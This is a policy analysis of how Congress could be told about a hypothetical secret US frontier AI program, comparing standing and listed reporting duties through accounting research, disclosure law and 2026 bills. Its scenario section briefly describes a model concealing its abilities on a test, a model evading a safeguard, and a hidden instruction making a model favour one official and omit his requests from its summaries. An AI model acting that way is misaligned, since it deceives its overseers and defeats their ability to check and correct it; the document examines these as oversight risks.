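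Under a standing duty, whether the legislature is "fully informed" is a matter of opinion, so a dishonest Director would risk little by signing, and requiring a signature would do little to reduce *h*.

### Do precise rules restrain managers?

Accountants have argued for decades about whether precise or vague standards better keep company managers honest, and researchers have tested this on people who prepare company accounts. Much of this research concerns leases. A company that leases a machine would often rather treat the payments as rent, because otherwise it must record the machine as an asset and the future payments as a debt. Until recently, the American standard required a company to record the debt if the lease covered at least 75 percent of the asset's useful life, while the international standard required it if the lease covered "the major part" of that life.

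Companies reacted to the American standard much as Kaplow's analysis would predict. *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting* (Hunter, Rose and colleagues) cites a 1988 study by Imhoff and Thomas of companies that had relied heavily on the kind of lease the standard now treated as debt. After the standard came out, these leases declined significantly, and leases that companies could treat as rent increased.

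In a survey published in 2002, Mark Nelson, John Elliott and Robin Tarpley asked 253 auditors at one large accounting firm about attempts to manipulate earnings, and the auditors described 515 occasions on which they thought a client was trying to do so. Managers tended to arrange transactions to satisfy the wording of precise standards and to rely on favorable judgments when standards were imprecise. Auditors were less likely to demand a correction when managers did either. Each kind of standard therefore had its own weakness, which managers seem to have found. Auditors could describe only the attempts they had noticed, and the record of secret programs is limited in the same way.

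Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, compared the two kinds of standard directly in two experiments with chief financial officers. Under the vague standard, the officers were less likely to report aggressively and agreed with one another more. The greater agreement is surprising if precise rules are meant to make everyone reach the same answer. A strong audit committee, the board members who oversee a company's accounts, made aggressive reporting less likely under the precise standard but had no effect under the vague one.

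Psaros and Trotman got a weaker result in the same direction in 2004. They asked participants whether a company had to combine another company's accounts with its own, and marginally more of them chose to leave the other company out when applying precise rules.

Peytcheva's 2018 experiment used a much simpler task. Participants saw a picture that could be either a duck or a rabbit, and had a financial incentive to call it a rabbit. Those given a general principle were less likely to do so than those given detailed rules when the picture was ambiguous, but not when it was fairly clear. Test results from a new AI model are often ambiguous, so this is a point in favor of a standing duty.

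### Managers with longer horizons

Hunter and colleagues suspected that these findings depended on the managers' incentives, so they repeated part of Agoglia and colleagues' lease experiment with 135 experienced preparers of accounts in the United States and Bangladesh. Participants played the controller of a company that would just miss its profit forecast if it recorded a lease as debt. The lease ran for seven years with an option to renew for an eighth, and participants had to judge whether the eighth year counted. Half received the 75 percent rule and half the "major part" wording. The researchers also told some participants that executives could sell their company stock at any time, and others that executives had to hold it for at least five years.

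Participants rated their decision from 1, definitely treating the lease as rent, to 10, definitely recording the debt. Under the vague wording, the average was 6.9 when executives could sell at once but 5.1 when they had to wait. Under the precise rule, the average was 0.8 higher when they had to wait, but this difference was not statistically significant. With long-term incentives, the vague standard restrained people less than the precise one.

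The researchers had expected this, reasoning that people focused on long-term goals would worry less about regulators and would use the vague wording to keep a long-term debt off the books. A secret program's staff might behave similarly if their careers depended on the program's success over several years. But the comparison is loose, because the result may depend on the fact that recording a lease adds a lasting debt to the company's balance sheet.

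The study also suggests why vague wording can be strict. When the researchers asked what percentage "the major part" meant, people who had worked with that wording answered 63 percent on average, well below the 75 percent in the American rule. Some of the restraint may therefore come from officials who imagine a stricter line than a drafter would have written. That can't fully explain the results, since they held when the researchers adjusted for these answers.

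The two lease studies disagree about why vague wording restrains people. Agoglia and colleagues found that participants worried about regulators second-guessing them and about describing the transaction truthfully. Hunter and colleagues found evidence only for the concern with truthfulness. If vague wording restrains people because they fear regulators, a standing duty will lose most of its force in a secret program that no regulator can examine, but it might keep some if they are restrained by a wish to describe things accurately.

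Schantl and Wagenhofer (2021), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, modeled a regulator choosing between the two approaches. In their model, principles gave investors more relevant information but were harder to enforce, and low penalties made them a worse choice. American intelligence law sets no specific penalty for leaving a committee less than fully informed, which on this model is a reason to prefer a list of reportable events.

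In a model by Gao, Sapra and Xue, described in Chicago Booth's *A Guide for More Accurate, Transparent Financial Reporting*, principles work better when the evidence about a company's accounts is strong, and rules work better when it is weak, because weak evidence lets managers manipulate the result. This seems to contradict the duck and rabbit experiment, in which principles did better with an ambiguous picture. The difference may be in the kind of dishonesty, since Peytcheva's participants were interpreting a picture with some money at stake, while the managers in the model set out to manipulate. A standing duty might therefore work better for an honest but hopeful Director, and a list for a scheming one. A legislature does not know which it will get, so it is reasonable to combine the two approaches, as the model supports for standard-setters.

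### Inside information and Form 8-K

Company law also has versions of the two reporting duties. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, imposes something close to a standing duty. A listed company must tell the public "as soon as possible" about inside information that directly concerns it. Inside information is precise, not yet public, and likely to affect the share price significantly if disclosed.

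The United States relies more on a list. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies to file a Form 8-K, usually within four business days, after certain events. These include bankruptcy, a major agreement outside the ordinary course of business, a change of auditor and the departure of a senior executive. In 2004, after the same scandals that led to the certification rules, the SEC lengthened the list and shortened the deadline.

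No general federal rule requires an American company to announce everything that matters to investors. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that silence alone does not violate the part of the SEC's main antifraud rule that covers misleading statements. Stock exchanges do tell companies to release important news quickly, so in practice the American system is closer to a hybrid than the 8-K list suggests.

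The EU's duty includes an exception much like "due regard". A company may delay disclosure on its own responsibility if, among other conditions, publicity would probably harm its legitimate interests and it can keep the information confidential. When it publishes the information, it must tell the regulator that it delayed and explain why in writing, though some countries require the explanation only on request. The regulator can therefore check the reasons for every delay that ends in disclosure. The exception for sensitive sources in American intelligence law has no equivalent step.

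The EU has had trouble deciding when a developing matter becomes reportable. In May 2005 the head of the carmaker Daimler discussed leaving early with the chairman of its supervisory board, but the company announced nothing until late July. In 2012 the Court of Justice ruled that an intermediate step in such a process could itself be inside information, so a company might have to disclose before it had made a final decision. In 2024 the EU changed the law so that, from June 2026, companies need to disclose only the final event of a drawn-out process, and it told the European Commission to draw up a list of examples. These changes moved the EU's standing duty to disclose inside information part of the way toward a list.

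The SEC has moved in the other direction on cyberattacks. Since December 2023, American companies have had to report a cybersecurity incident on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. They must decide without unreasonable delay, but the deadline still depends on the judgment of whoever must report, as does the 14-day deadline in the intelligence agencies' directive. Some companies responded by reporting incidents they had not yet found to be material. In May 2024 an SEC official asked them to report those incidents in a different section of the form, so that investors could tell which incidents were material.

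### How far a company resembles a secret program

A listed company can rarely hide bad news for long, because auditors examine its accounts every year and investors compare its statements with its results. When the news comes out, a regulator can treat a sudden fall in the share price as evidence that the information was important, and trading records may show who knew earlier. Shareholders can also sue over misleading statements. A secret program has no share price, and its committee may never find out what it was not told.

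Companies also have a reason to volunteer information. Investors who suspect that a quiet company is hiding something can sell its shares, which puts pressure on managers before any law applies. A committee can apply similar pressure only if it is willing to cut a program's budget because it has heard too little. Members who support the program will be reluctant to do that, and those who oppose it may cut the budget whatever the program reports.

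The experiments are better evidence about how to word a trigger than about whether officials will report at all. Every participant in the lease studies had to classify a transaction they were given, and none could leave the lease out of the accounts and tell nobody. Their behavior is a fair guide to how a Director might treat a training run close to a threshold, since the temptation to stay just below it is similar. It is a much weaker guide to whether a Director would report a break-in that only three engineers know about.

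## Which existing duties would reach a secret US frontier AI program?

Congress appears to have passed no law that specifically requires the government to report a secret frontier AI program. The laws that could apply were written for spying, atomic energy, secret military programs and autonomous weapons. Different laws apply to different agencies, so what a committee could expect to hear depends on who runs the program. There is no public evidence that the government has such a program, so the table covers five hypothetical hosts.

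| Who runs the program | Duty | Type | Who hears | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intelligence agency | Report all intelligence activities, and give notice before starting a controlled access program | Hybrid | Intelligence committees, plus the appropriations committees and party leaders for a new controlled access program | "Due regard" for secrets, and doubt about whether training a model is an intelligence activity |
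| The Energy Department or one of its laboratories | Keep committees informed of the Secretary's activities | Standing | Committees with jurisdiction over the Secretary's functions | No deadline or named events, and doubt about work for other agencies |
| The Defense Department | Notices about special access programs, autonomous weapons and sensitive cyber operations | Listed-event | Defense committees | Nothing about training runs or test results |
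| A White House body | The President's duty to keep the intelligence committees informed, if the work is an intelligence activity | Hybrid, or none | Intelligence committees, or nobody | Policy work and research outside intelligence |
| A company under classified contract | None of its own, but the agency that hired it may owe one | Depends on the agency | The agency's committees | The agency may know less than the company |

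### Is training a model an "intelligence activity"?

If the CIA or the NSA ran the program, the agency's head would have to keep the intelligence committees fully and currently informed of it, provided the work was an "intelligence activity", a term Congress left largely undefined.

The best argument that training a model is an intelligence activity comes from Executive Order 12333, the presidential order that sets out what the intelligence agencies may do. It defines intelligence activities as everything the agencies have authority to do under the order, including research. If the NSA may train a frontier model at all, the training is probably an intelligence activity. It would probably also be a significant one, since a large training run is expensive and the Senate committee expected in 1991 to hear of important new program initiatives.

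An agency could reply that it was only buying computing capacity. That argument is reasonable for most of the software an agency builds, since committees do not want notice of every routine tool, such as a spam filter. It is much less convincing for a frontier model, but the difference is one of degree, and the agency would be the first to decide where a given model falls. The model's purpose does not settle the matter either. Software that translates intercepted calls is plainly an intelligence tool, but a general-purpose model might translate calls, write software and help plan a cyberattack, and its builders may not know which of these it will do well until they have trained it.

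The argument is weaker for programs outside the intelligence agencies. The U.S. Code extends the duty to intelligence activities "carried out for or on behalf of" any part of the government, so the NSA could not avoid it by asking a laboratory to train the model. If a laboratory instead trained a model for scientific research and gave the NSA a copy a year later, the intelligence committees should hear how the NSA uses the copy. They would have a much weaker claim to hear how the laboratory made the model, including any alarming test results from that year.

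The rule on controlled access programs is clearer, because an agency must notify Congress before establishing one. Congress strengthened the rule in December 2024 with a provision that also covers compartments and subcompartments within these programs. However, the statute defines a controlled access program as one that the agencies create or manage under Intelligence Community Directive 906, which the executive branch wrote and can replace. An agency that protected its AI work under another secrecy arrangement would not have to give this notice, though the general duty would still apply.

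### The Energy Department and the duty from 1977

The Energy Department is a plausible host because its national laboratories already run some of the government's largest computers. The standing duty Congress gave the Secretary of Energy in 1977 is still law, as section 2259 of title 42 of the U.S. Code.

Read literally, the Energy Secretary's duty would cover an AI project. As enacted, the text requires the Secretary to keep the committees with jurisdiction over his functions informed about "the activities of the Secretary", and it does not limit those activities to atomic energy. The neighboring provisions are narrower. The duty on the Defense and State Departments covers only "national security considerations of nuclear technology", and other agencies must answer requests only about their work in nuclear energy. Congress evidently knew how to limit a duty to nuclear matters but did not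 do so for the Secretary. It had also created the Energy Department only weeks earlier, and the Secretary's responsibilities already included oil, gas and electricity.

A lawyer could argue for a narrower reading because the sentence is in the Atomic Energy Act, in a chapter that reassigns the work of a committee that dealt only with atomic energy. On the broad reading, a law about closing that committee also required the Secretary to keep Congress fully informed about all the department's work, including oil reserves and refrigerator efficiency, and Congress may not have meant to create so wide a duty in passing. The broad reading fits the words better, but no court is known to have chosen between the two, and a department that preferred not to report could adopt the narrow one in good faith.

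The dispute would matter less if the model worked on nuclear weapons, because both readings would then cover it.

The 1977 duty is in some ways stricter than the intelligence statute, because it has no "due regard" exception that the Secretary could cite to withhold a sensitive fact. But it sets no deadline, requires nothing in writing, and does not mention plans or failures, which the intelligence statute explicitly requires agencies to report. A Secretary could comply by giving one briefing a year and spending five minutes of it on AI.

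It is also unclear what counts as the Secretary's own activity. Contractors run most of the national laboratories, and the laboratories do paid work for other agencies. If the Defense Department hired a laboratory to train a model, the Secretary might say that he was only providing the building and the computers. The words "for or on behalf of" in the intelligence statute prevent this argument, but the 1977 law lacks them.

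The Secretary must also decide which committees to tell. The law refers only to those with jurisdiction under House and Senate rules. The armed services committees oversee the nuclear weapons laboratories, and other committees oversee civilian science. A general-purpose model could fall under either group's jurisdiction, so each might assume the other had been told.

### What the Defense Department must report

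The intelligence agencies have a general standing duty to keep the intelligence committees informed, but the Defense Department appears to have no similar duty to the armed services committees. The NSA is part of the department but counts as an intelligence agency, so it reports to the intelligence committees. For the department's other secret work, Congress relies on lists of what must be reported.

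A special access program has stricter secrecy rules than its level of classification would normally require. Under section 119 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, the Defense Department must notify the defense committees and wait 30 days before starting one, and must report on existing programs every year. The Secretary may leave especially sensitive information out of the yearly report, but must then give it to the chair and senior minority member of each committee.

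Congress has also required several AI notices through the annual defense acts. They center on the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The department must tell the defense committees when it changes the directive or waives its requirements, and it must report each year on the weapons.

These notices would reveal little about a program that trains models. The directive governs weapons and does not apply to cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that could break into a foreign power station. Training a model requires no change to the directive and no waiver. The committees might hear of the model only when the department put it into a weapon, perhaps a year or more after its training. If the department used the model in a risky cyber operation, the separate 48-hour notice might apply, but it would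 also come only after the operation.

President Trump signed the defense act for 2026 on December 18, 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The act went further by creating an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) described the committee's task as studying the military implications of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of work) and other advanced systems, which is close to the subject of a frontier program. LawAI, a legal research organization, explains that officials will use the committee to make policy on evaluating and governing such systems and reducing their risks. The act also requires a standard way of assessing the models the Pentagon already uses.

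The steering committee belongs to the executive branch, so creating it did not create a duty to report listed events to Congress. It could still help the defense committees indirectly. Writing a policy on evaluating advanced models will produce documents that the committees can request, and if assessments are standard, members can notice when one is missing. But a policy can be complete without mentioning any particular training run.

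### The Super Intelligence Force

As far as the public record shows, the White House has only a policy body for AI. On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's approach to AI, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) connects the name to an executive order from five days earlier, which told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in many official documents. The order does not cover statutes.

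The force has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and the proper role of government. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it will go to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Under its charter, as reported in the press, the force is also to consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to notify the government of security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. The executive branch would receive these notifications, but Congress would learn what was in them only if the law also required officials to pass that information on.

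Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress. When Congress creates a body by statute, as it did with the Atomic Energy Commission, it can include a duty to inform in that statute. If a President creates the body by announcement instead, he decides what it reports and to whom.

Clayton's two positions resemble those of Lewis Strauss, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission while advising Eisenhower. As Director of National Intelligence, Clayton must keep the intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities. As head of the force, he advises the President on matters well beyond intelligence. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, described the new role as leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. If he learned of a model's worrying test result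 at a meeting of the force, he could treat it as part of his confidential advice to the President. A committee could reply that he must report any intelligence activity, wherever he hears of it, but that argument would fail if no intelligence agency had built or used the model.

If a White House body ran the program itself, the law would reach it only if it were an intelligence activity. The President's own duty and the duty on agency heads, which extends to "other entities" of the government, both cover only intelligence activities, so neither would reach a research project that White House staff ran for economic or scientific reasons. However, a White House body has no laboratories or large computers, so it would have to borrow them from an agency, and that agency's duties would then apply.

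Even a policy body can do secret work with AI companies. Tucker (August 2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House was developing secret safety measures with them, and that lawmakers had attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". None of the duties in the table clearly requires anyone to tell a committee about such an arrangement.

### Companies on classified networks

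The government's best-known classified AI work in late 2026 is its use of commercial models. Four frontier AI companies signed Pentagon contracts in 2025, each worth up to $200 million. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon reached agreements in May 2026 with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". Anthropic was not included because it was in a dispute with the department over limits on military use of its models.

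Under these agreements, companies build the models and the government uses them. A secret program could instead hire a company to train a model for the government alone. In either case, the laws in the table do not require the company to inform Congress. The agency that hired it must report whatever its own duty covers, but can report only what the company has told it. For example, if the company's engineers see a model evade a safeguard and do not tell the agency, the agency cannot report it to a committee.

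A Senate bill, S. 5601, would partly close this gap. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced it on September 29, 2026, and it went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the bill would cover companies that meet two tests. A company must have, or be seeking, Defense Department contracts for AI worth at least $100 million in total. It must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous three years, or use a model from a company that did.

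The bill would have the Secretary of Defense write the reporting rules within 180 days. A company would have 72 hours to notify the Pentagon of anything that presents an acute national security risk, such as the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The Secretary would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees, so the committees could learn of a theft up to ten days after the company discovered it.

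Ten days is fast enough for a committee to ask questions during the investigation, although the thief would have the model by then. It is also much faster than the State Department has tended to report agreements. But the company and then the Pentagon each get a chance to decide that the event does not qualify, and the word "acute" gives both some discretion.

Other events would have a longer deadline. Vincent reports that companies would have seven days to tell the Pentagon about a material vulnerability in a model or worrying behavior by it. The seven days would start only once the company found the issue material, much like the deadline for American companies to disclose a cyberattack. Neither Vincent nor The Vanguard USA mentions a duty to pass these reports on to Congress. If the bill contains none, the committees would hear about a stolen model within days but might not hear that a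 model had acted on its own, unless the company or the Pentagon considered that an acute risk too.

Companies would also have to certify at least every 90 days that the information they had given the Pentagon was still accurate and complete. To keep concealing an incident, a company would have to repeatedly sign false certifications. This requirement comes close to a nothing-to-report certificate, but the certificate would go to the Pentagon rather than the committees.

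The bill's largest limit is that it covers only contractors. If the Defense Department trained a model with its own staff and computers, no company would have anything to report. A CIA or Energy Department contract would not count towards the $100 million. The reports would go to the armed services committees, so the intelligence committees might not hear of a theft that affected the agencies they oversee.

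### When several bodies share the program

A real program might be spread across several agencies. For example, the Defense Department might pay for a model that a company trains on computers at an Energy Department laboratory, and the NSA might plan to use it to analyze intercepted messages.

The Secretary of Energy should tell the committees overseeing the laboratory that it is hosting the work, but may know little about the model. If the Defense Department had made the work a special access program, it would have notified the defense committees before the program started, long before there were any test results. The intelligence committees should hear about the training if the company was doing it for the NSA. If the NSA was only a likely customer, its head might reasonably wait to tell them until the agency received the model. The company would report to whichever official managed its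 contract.

Each committee could receive an accurate notice about its own part of the program, but none of these laws would make anyone responsible for describing the whole. Members might not be able to put the parts together themselves, since access to one program gives a member no automatic right to see another committee's papers. Stuart Symington had this problem with atomic weapons, even though he was a senior member of two committees that needed the facts.

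The choice of host also determines which members of Congress hear about the program. A President might place it in a laboratory only because the computers are there, but could also move it to avoid the intelligence committees, and the law would not require an explanation.

### The defense bills for 2027

Congress usually adds reporting duties of this kind through the annual defense authorization act. The bill for 2027 was unfinished in early December 2026. President Trump sent Congress his budget request on April 3, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its version, S. 4784, on June 15. A motion to take it up failed in the Senate on July 14 with a vote of 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed to end debate, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

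In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) listed negotiating and passing a joint House and Senate text among the session's remaining tasks. The main obstacles were total defense spending and the prospect of more fighting with Iran. By December 1, lawmakers were also trying to add limits on AI chip exports to China.

The drafts contain some AI provisions on autonomous weapons policy, buying AI and adversaries' capabilities. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress to add stronger safeguards for military AI. Nobody appears to have proposed a standing duty to keep a committee informed about frontier models.

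The Senate version of the FY2027 NDAA contains many reporting requirements and restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). A drafter of a reporting duty might want to borrow the travel restriction, which is a mild punishment but applies without a court or a prosecutor.

A delay to the defense bill can also delay intelligence law. For example, Congress included its December 2024 changes to the controlled access rules in that year's defense act.

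The committees can also learn about a frontier program through the budget, because such a program needs a lot of expensive hardware. The Pentagon's public request for 2027 includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That request is not evidence of a secret program, but it shows how much the committees can learn from a budget.

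The administration asked for this money through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. House appropriators called the approach "risky and uncoordinated" and argued that recurring purchases should go through the annual bills. Their concern also applies to oversight, because an agency that receives a single large sum has to explain less to Congress than one that must return for money every year, as the Atomic Energy Commission eventually had to.

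### A new committee on AI

In September 2026, Democratic senators Ruben Gallego of Arizona and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico separately asked the Senate's leaders for a bipartisan select committee (one set up for a particular purpose) on AI. Luján argued that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" and promised that the new committee would complement the existing ones. His letter did not specify the committee's members or detailed jurisdiction, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026).

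The November election gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, which made the proposals more likely to succeed. John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked both candidates for Senate Democratic leader to support a select committee. One of them, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, said "I do think we need a joint committee", meaning one with members from both chambers. He lost on December 1 to Chuck Schumer, who had not said where he stood. In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, had declined in October to rule out a select panel.

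The objections to a select committee on AI come mainly from people who already run committees. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* quotes Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, as saying that taking the issue away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Ron Wyden, who is due to chair the Senate Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics first, and Bernie Sanders did not immediately endorse the idea. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the news outlet Semafor that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel to protect their own jurisdictions.

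These chairs have an obvious interest, but the objection has some merit. The existing committees have cleared staff, secure rooms and years of dealings with the agencies, and a new committee would start without them. Supporters can best reply that no existing committee would see the whole of the shared program described above. Earlier efforts also give reason for doubt. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that past working groups and new committees on AI produced little beyond basic proposals and road maps.

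Congress would have to amend existing law before officials owed a new committee the same reports on a secret program, because the intelligence statutes name the intelligence committees and the rules on special access programs name the defense committees. President Trump could veto an amendment, and the incoming Democratic majorities, at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, are short of the two-thirds needed to override him.

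The 1977 law requires the Energy Secretary to keep informed whichever committees have jurisdiction under each chamber's rules. If the House or Senate gave a new committee jurisdiction over the department's AI work, the Secretary would have to keep that committee informed without any new statute. On the broad reading of the law, this is the only standing duty in the table that a chamber could on its own extend to an AI committee.

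For everything else, a chamber could adopt a resolution asking agencies to keep the new committee informed. The Senate did this for its intelligence committee in 1976, and the agencies largely cooperated.

Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (December 4, 2026) reported that lawmakers had not decided whether to create a new Senate committee and had no clear consensus on what an AI law should contain. Mandatory incident reporting was among the leading proposals. S. 5601 will lapse if Congress does not pass it before new members take their seats in January, although its sponsors could reintroduce it.

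## What would each design catch in such a program?

Suppose Congress passed a reporting law for a secret frontier AI program instead of relying on older statutes. It could write a standing duty, a list of triggers or a hybrid. Like the program at the beginning, this one is imaginary, with a Director who runs it and a single committee that oversees it. Over two years, twelve things happen in the program that the committee would want to know about. Five of them would fit easily on a list of triggers.

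### Five events that fit a list

The drafters knew roughly what an AI program does, so they wrote five triggers, each with a 48-hour deadline:

- a training run of more than 10^27 operations begins
- a test shows that the model's dangerous skills, such as breaking into computers, exceed a set level
- an agency that has not used the model before gains access to it
- somebody steals the model's weights
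- spending exceeds the approved budget by more than 15 percent

Each event normally leaves a number, a signed agreement or an alarm in the program's records, so an honest official can usually tell whether it happened. Theft is the hardest of the five to be sure about, because staff have to notice it first. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends that the military, the intelligence agencies and other government bodies agree on guidelines for protecting weights from theft, which suggests that they have no common standard yet.

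The trigger for dangerous skills has a different weakness, since a Director can avoid it by not running the test. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, found a similar flaw in their own proposal. They want governments to notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorizing a cyber weapon that can act without human approval of each attack. But their trigger depends on the government's internal finding that it has established who is responsible for the weapon, so a government can avoid giving notice by never making that finding. They conclude that the authorization itself must trigger the duty. The same fix would work for the AI program. The Director could be required to report to the committee within 48 hours of the end of every large training run, giving the results of the required tests or admitting that nobody ran them.

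### Seven events that do not

The other seven events come from concerns in published work about how governments might misuse AI, or from recent disputes.

Halfway through the first year, a White House aide replaces the program's chief engineer as the person who approves changes to the model's instructions, without a signed order. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* explains why this change would matter. Soldiers and officials help keep governments in check by refusing or delaying unlawful orders, as some South Korean commanders did during the constitutional crisis of 2024. If a model does their work instead, that check may disappear, and the people who can instruct the model gain power.

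Informal changes of this kind happen. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) quotes two anonymous former officials as saying that officials at the Commerce Department's small AI testing center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. That change affected who supervises the testers, not who commands a model. But a trigger covering "changes to the chain of command" might miss a similar arrangement because the official chart stays the same.

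In the second event, an engineer adds a hidden instruction that makes the model favor one official. The model answers his requests first and leaves them out of its activity summaries. Forethought worries about "personally loyal" systems of this sort. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, describes how such a system, if used to search government records for crimes, could examine the leaders' opponents closely and ignore their allies, and how a defendant would find the bias very hard to prove in court. The people who know about a hidden instruction are likely to be the ones who wanted it, and the favored official might be the Director.

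The model normally needs human approval before it acts on a computer outside the program. Then, during an urgent operation, a senior official phones the team and tells them to switch off this safeguard. The team means to restore it the next day but forgets.

The program's chief tester later advises the Director to postpone a training run. The Director reads the advice, disagrees and goes ahead. Managers often overrule advice, so an honest Director could easily regard this as ordinary management.

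The model might appear to conceal its abilities on one test, and the staff might repeat the test with different settings until the problem goes away, then file only the last result. Recent events show how easily test results can go unpublished without anyone breaking a rule. The Commerce Department's testing center stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and in August 2026 Congress began asking why. The White House has also not made public the framework it uses to test companies' models before release. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part. Neither case is evidence that anyone hid a bad result.

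The program's lawyers also adopt a new legal reading, which allows the model to analyze information about Americans if another agency bought it legally. Guariglia (2026), in a statement for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned about combining AI with existing surveillance and "mostly classified legal interpretations". The agencies can already buy people's location data, and AI could assemble such records into a detailed picture of one person's private life. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona voiced a similar fear during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, when he accused the department of trying to obtain "every tool they have to surveil U.S. citizens" (Axios, *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight*, 2026). He made the accusation in the middle of a fight, but a change in legal advice could permit the use of AI he described.

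Finally, the executive branch moves the work to another agency. Malik and colleagues point out that the same American cyber operation is reported to different committees depending on whether intelligence or military law governs it. The reporting law in the imaginary program names the Director, so the duty might end when the team, the computers and the model pass to somebody else.

The table compares what each design would require. It assumes that the standing duty uses the wording of the model clause at the beginning, which covers "all activities of the Program", including significant plans and failures.

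| Event | List of five triggers | Standing duty | Hybrid duty | Why the program might stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run above a set size | Yes | Yes | Yes, within 48 hours | Staff divide the work into smaller runs |
| Dangerous-capability result | Yes | Yes | Yes, within 48 hours | Nobody runs the test, or officials call the score preliminary |
| New user agency | Yes | Yes | Yes, within 48 hours | Officials describe the access as a trial |
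| Theft of the model | Yes | Yes | Yes, within 48 hours | Nobody has noticed, or investigators ask for silence |
| Cost overrun | Yes | Yes | Yes, within 48 hours | Managers charge the extra spending to another budget |
| Change in who can command the model | No | Yes | Yes, with no fixed deadline | The official chart has not changed |
| Hidden instruction favoring one official | No | Yes | Yes, with no fixed deadline | Those who know about it wanted it |
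| Safeguard dropped by oral order | No | Yes | Yes, with no fixed deadline | No document exists, and the change seemed temporary |
| Safety dissent overruled | No | Arguable | Arguable | It looks like ordinary management |
| Unwelcome test result set aside | No | Yes | Yes, with no fixed deadline | A later and better result replaced it |
| New legal reading permitting domestic use | No | Arguable until someone acts on it | Arguable until someone acts on it | Lawyers treat their advice as confidential |
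| Move of the work to another agency | No | Yes, before the move | Yes, before the move | Each agency assumes that the other has told the committee |

A drafter who had seen this table could add some of the seven events to the list. The intelligence agencies' directive already treats significant new legal interpretations as a trigger, and a planned move to another agency involves paperwork that could start a waiting period. Changes to safeguards are harder to list, because programs adjust safety settings constantly and the committee does not want to hear about each change. Listing "a hidden instruction" would be easy but would achieve little, since the notice would have to come from someone who knew of the instruction and wanted the committee to know.

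O'Keefe argues more generally that Congress cannot anticipate all the choices involved in building a government AI system, let alone write rules for them. He proposes that Congress ban AI from certain sensitive uses, such as criminal investigations and domestic intelligence, until it has approved a specific system by law. To get approval, the President would have to describe the model, its safeguards, its users and its test results. As with the waiting periods in atomic energy law, officials who kept quiet would have no permission to act. But O'Keefe would let agencies develop and test systems without approval, so in the imaginary program, the training run, the overruled dissent and the discarded result could all occur before anyone had to go to Congress.

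### How often would each design have to work?

Coverage on paper does not tell the committee how many events it would catch. Let *n* be the number of important events, *k* the number that the list covers and *l* the chance that the program reports a listed event in time and in terms the committee can understand. Let *s* be the same chance for any event under a standing duty. The list then catches about *kl* events and the standing duty about *ns*. The standing duty catches more when

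*s* / *l* > *k* / *n*.

With five of twelve events on the list, the standing duty has to be more than about 42 percent as reliable as the list.

With illustrative rates of 0.85 for *l* and 0.35 for *s*, the ratio is about 41 percent, so the two designs are almost level. The list catches 5 × 0.85, or 4.25, events, and the standing duty catches 12 × 0.35, or 4.2. A hybrid catches the same 4.25 listed events plus 7 × 0.35, or 2.45, of the others, for a total of 6.7.

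The value for *l* has some support. Congress apparently received 80 to 85 percent of the executive agreements it should have received under the original Case-Zablocki Act, although many arrived late. There is no comparable figure for *s*, and 0.35 is a guess that brings the two designs close together.

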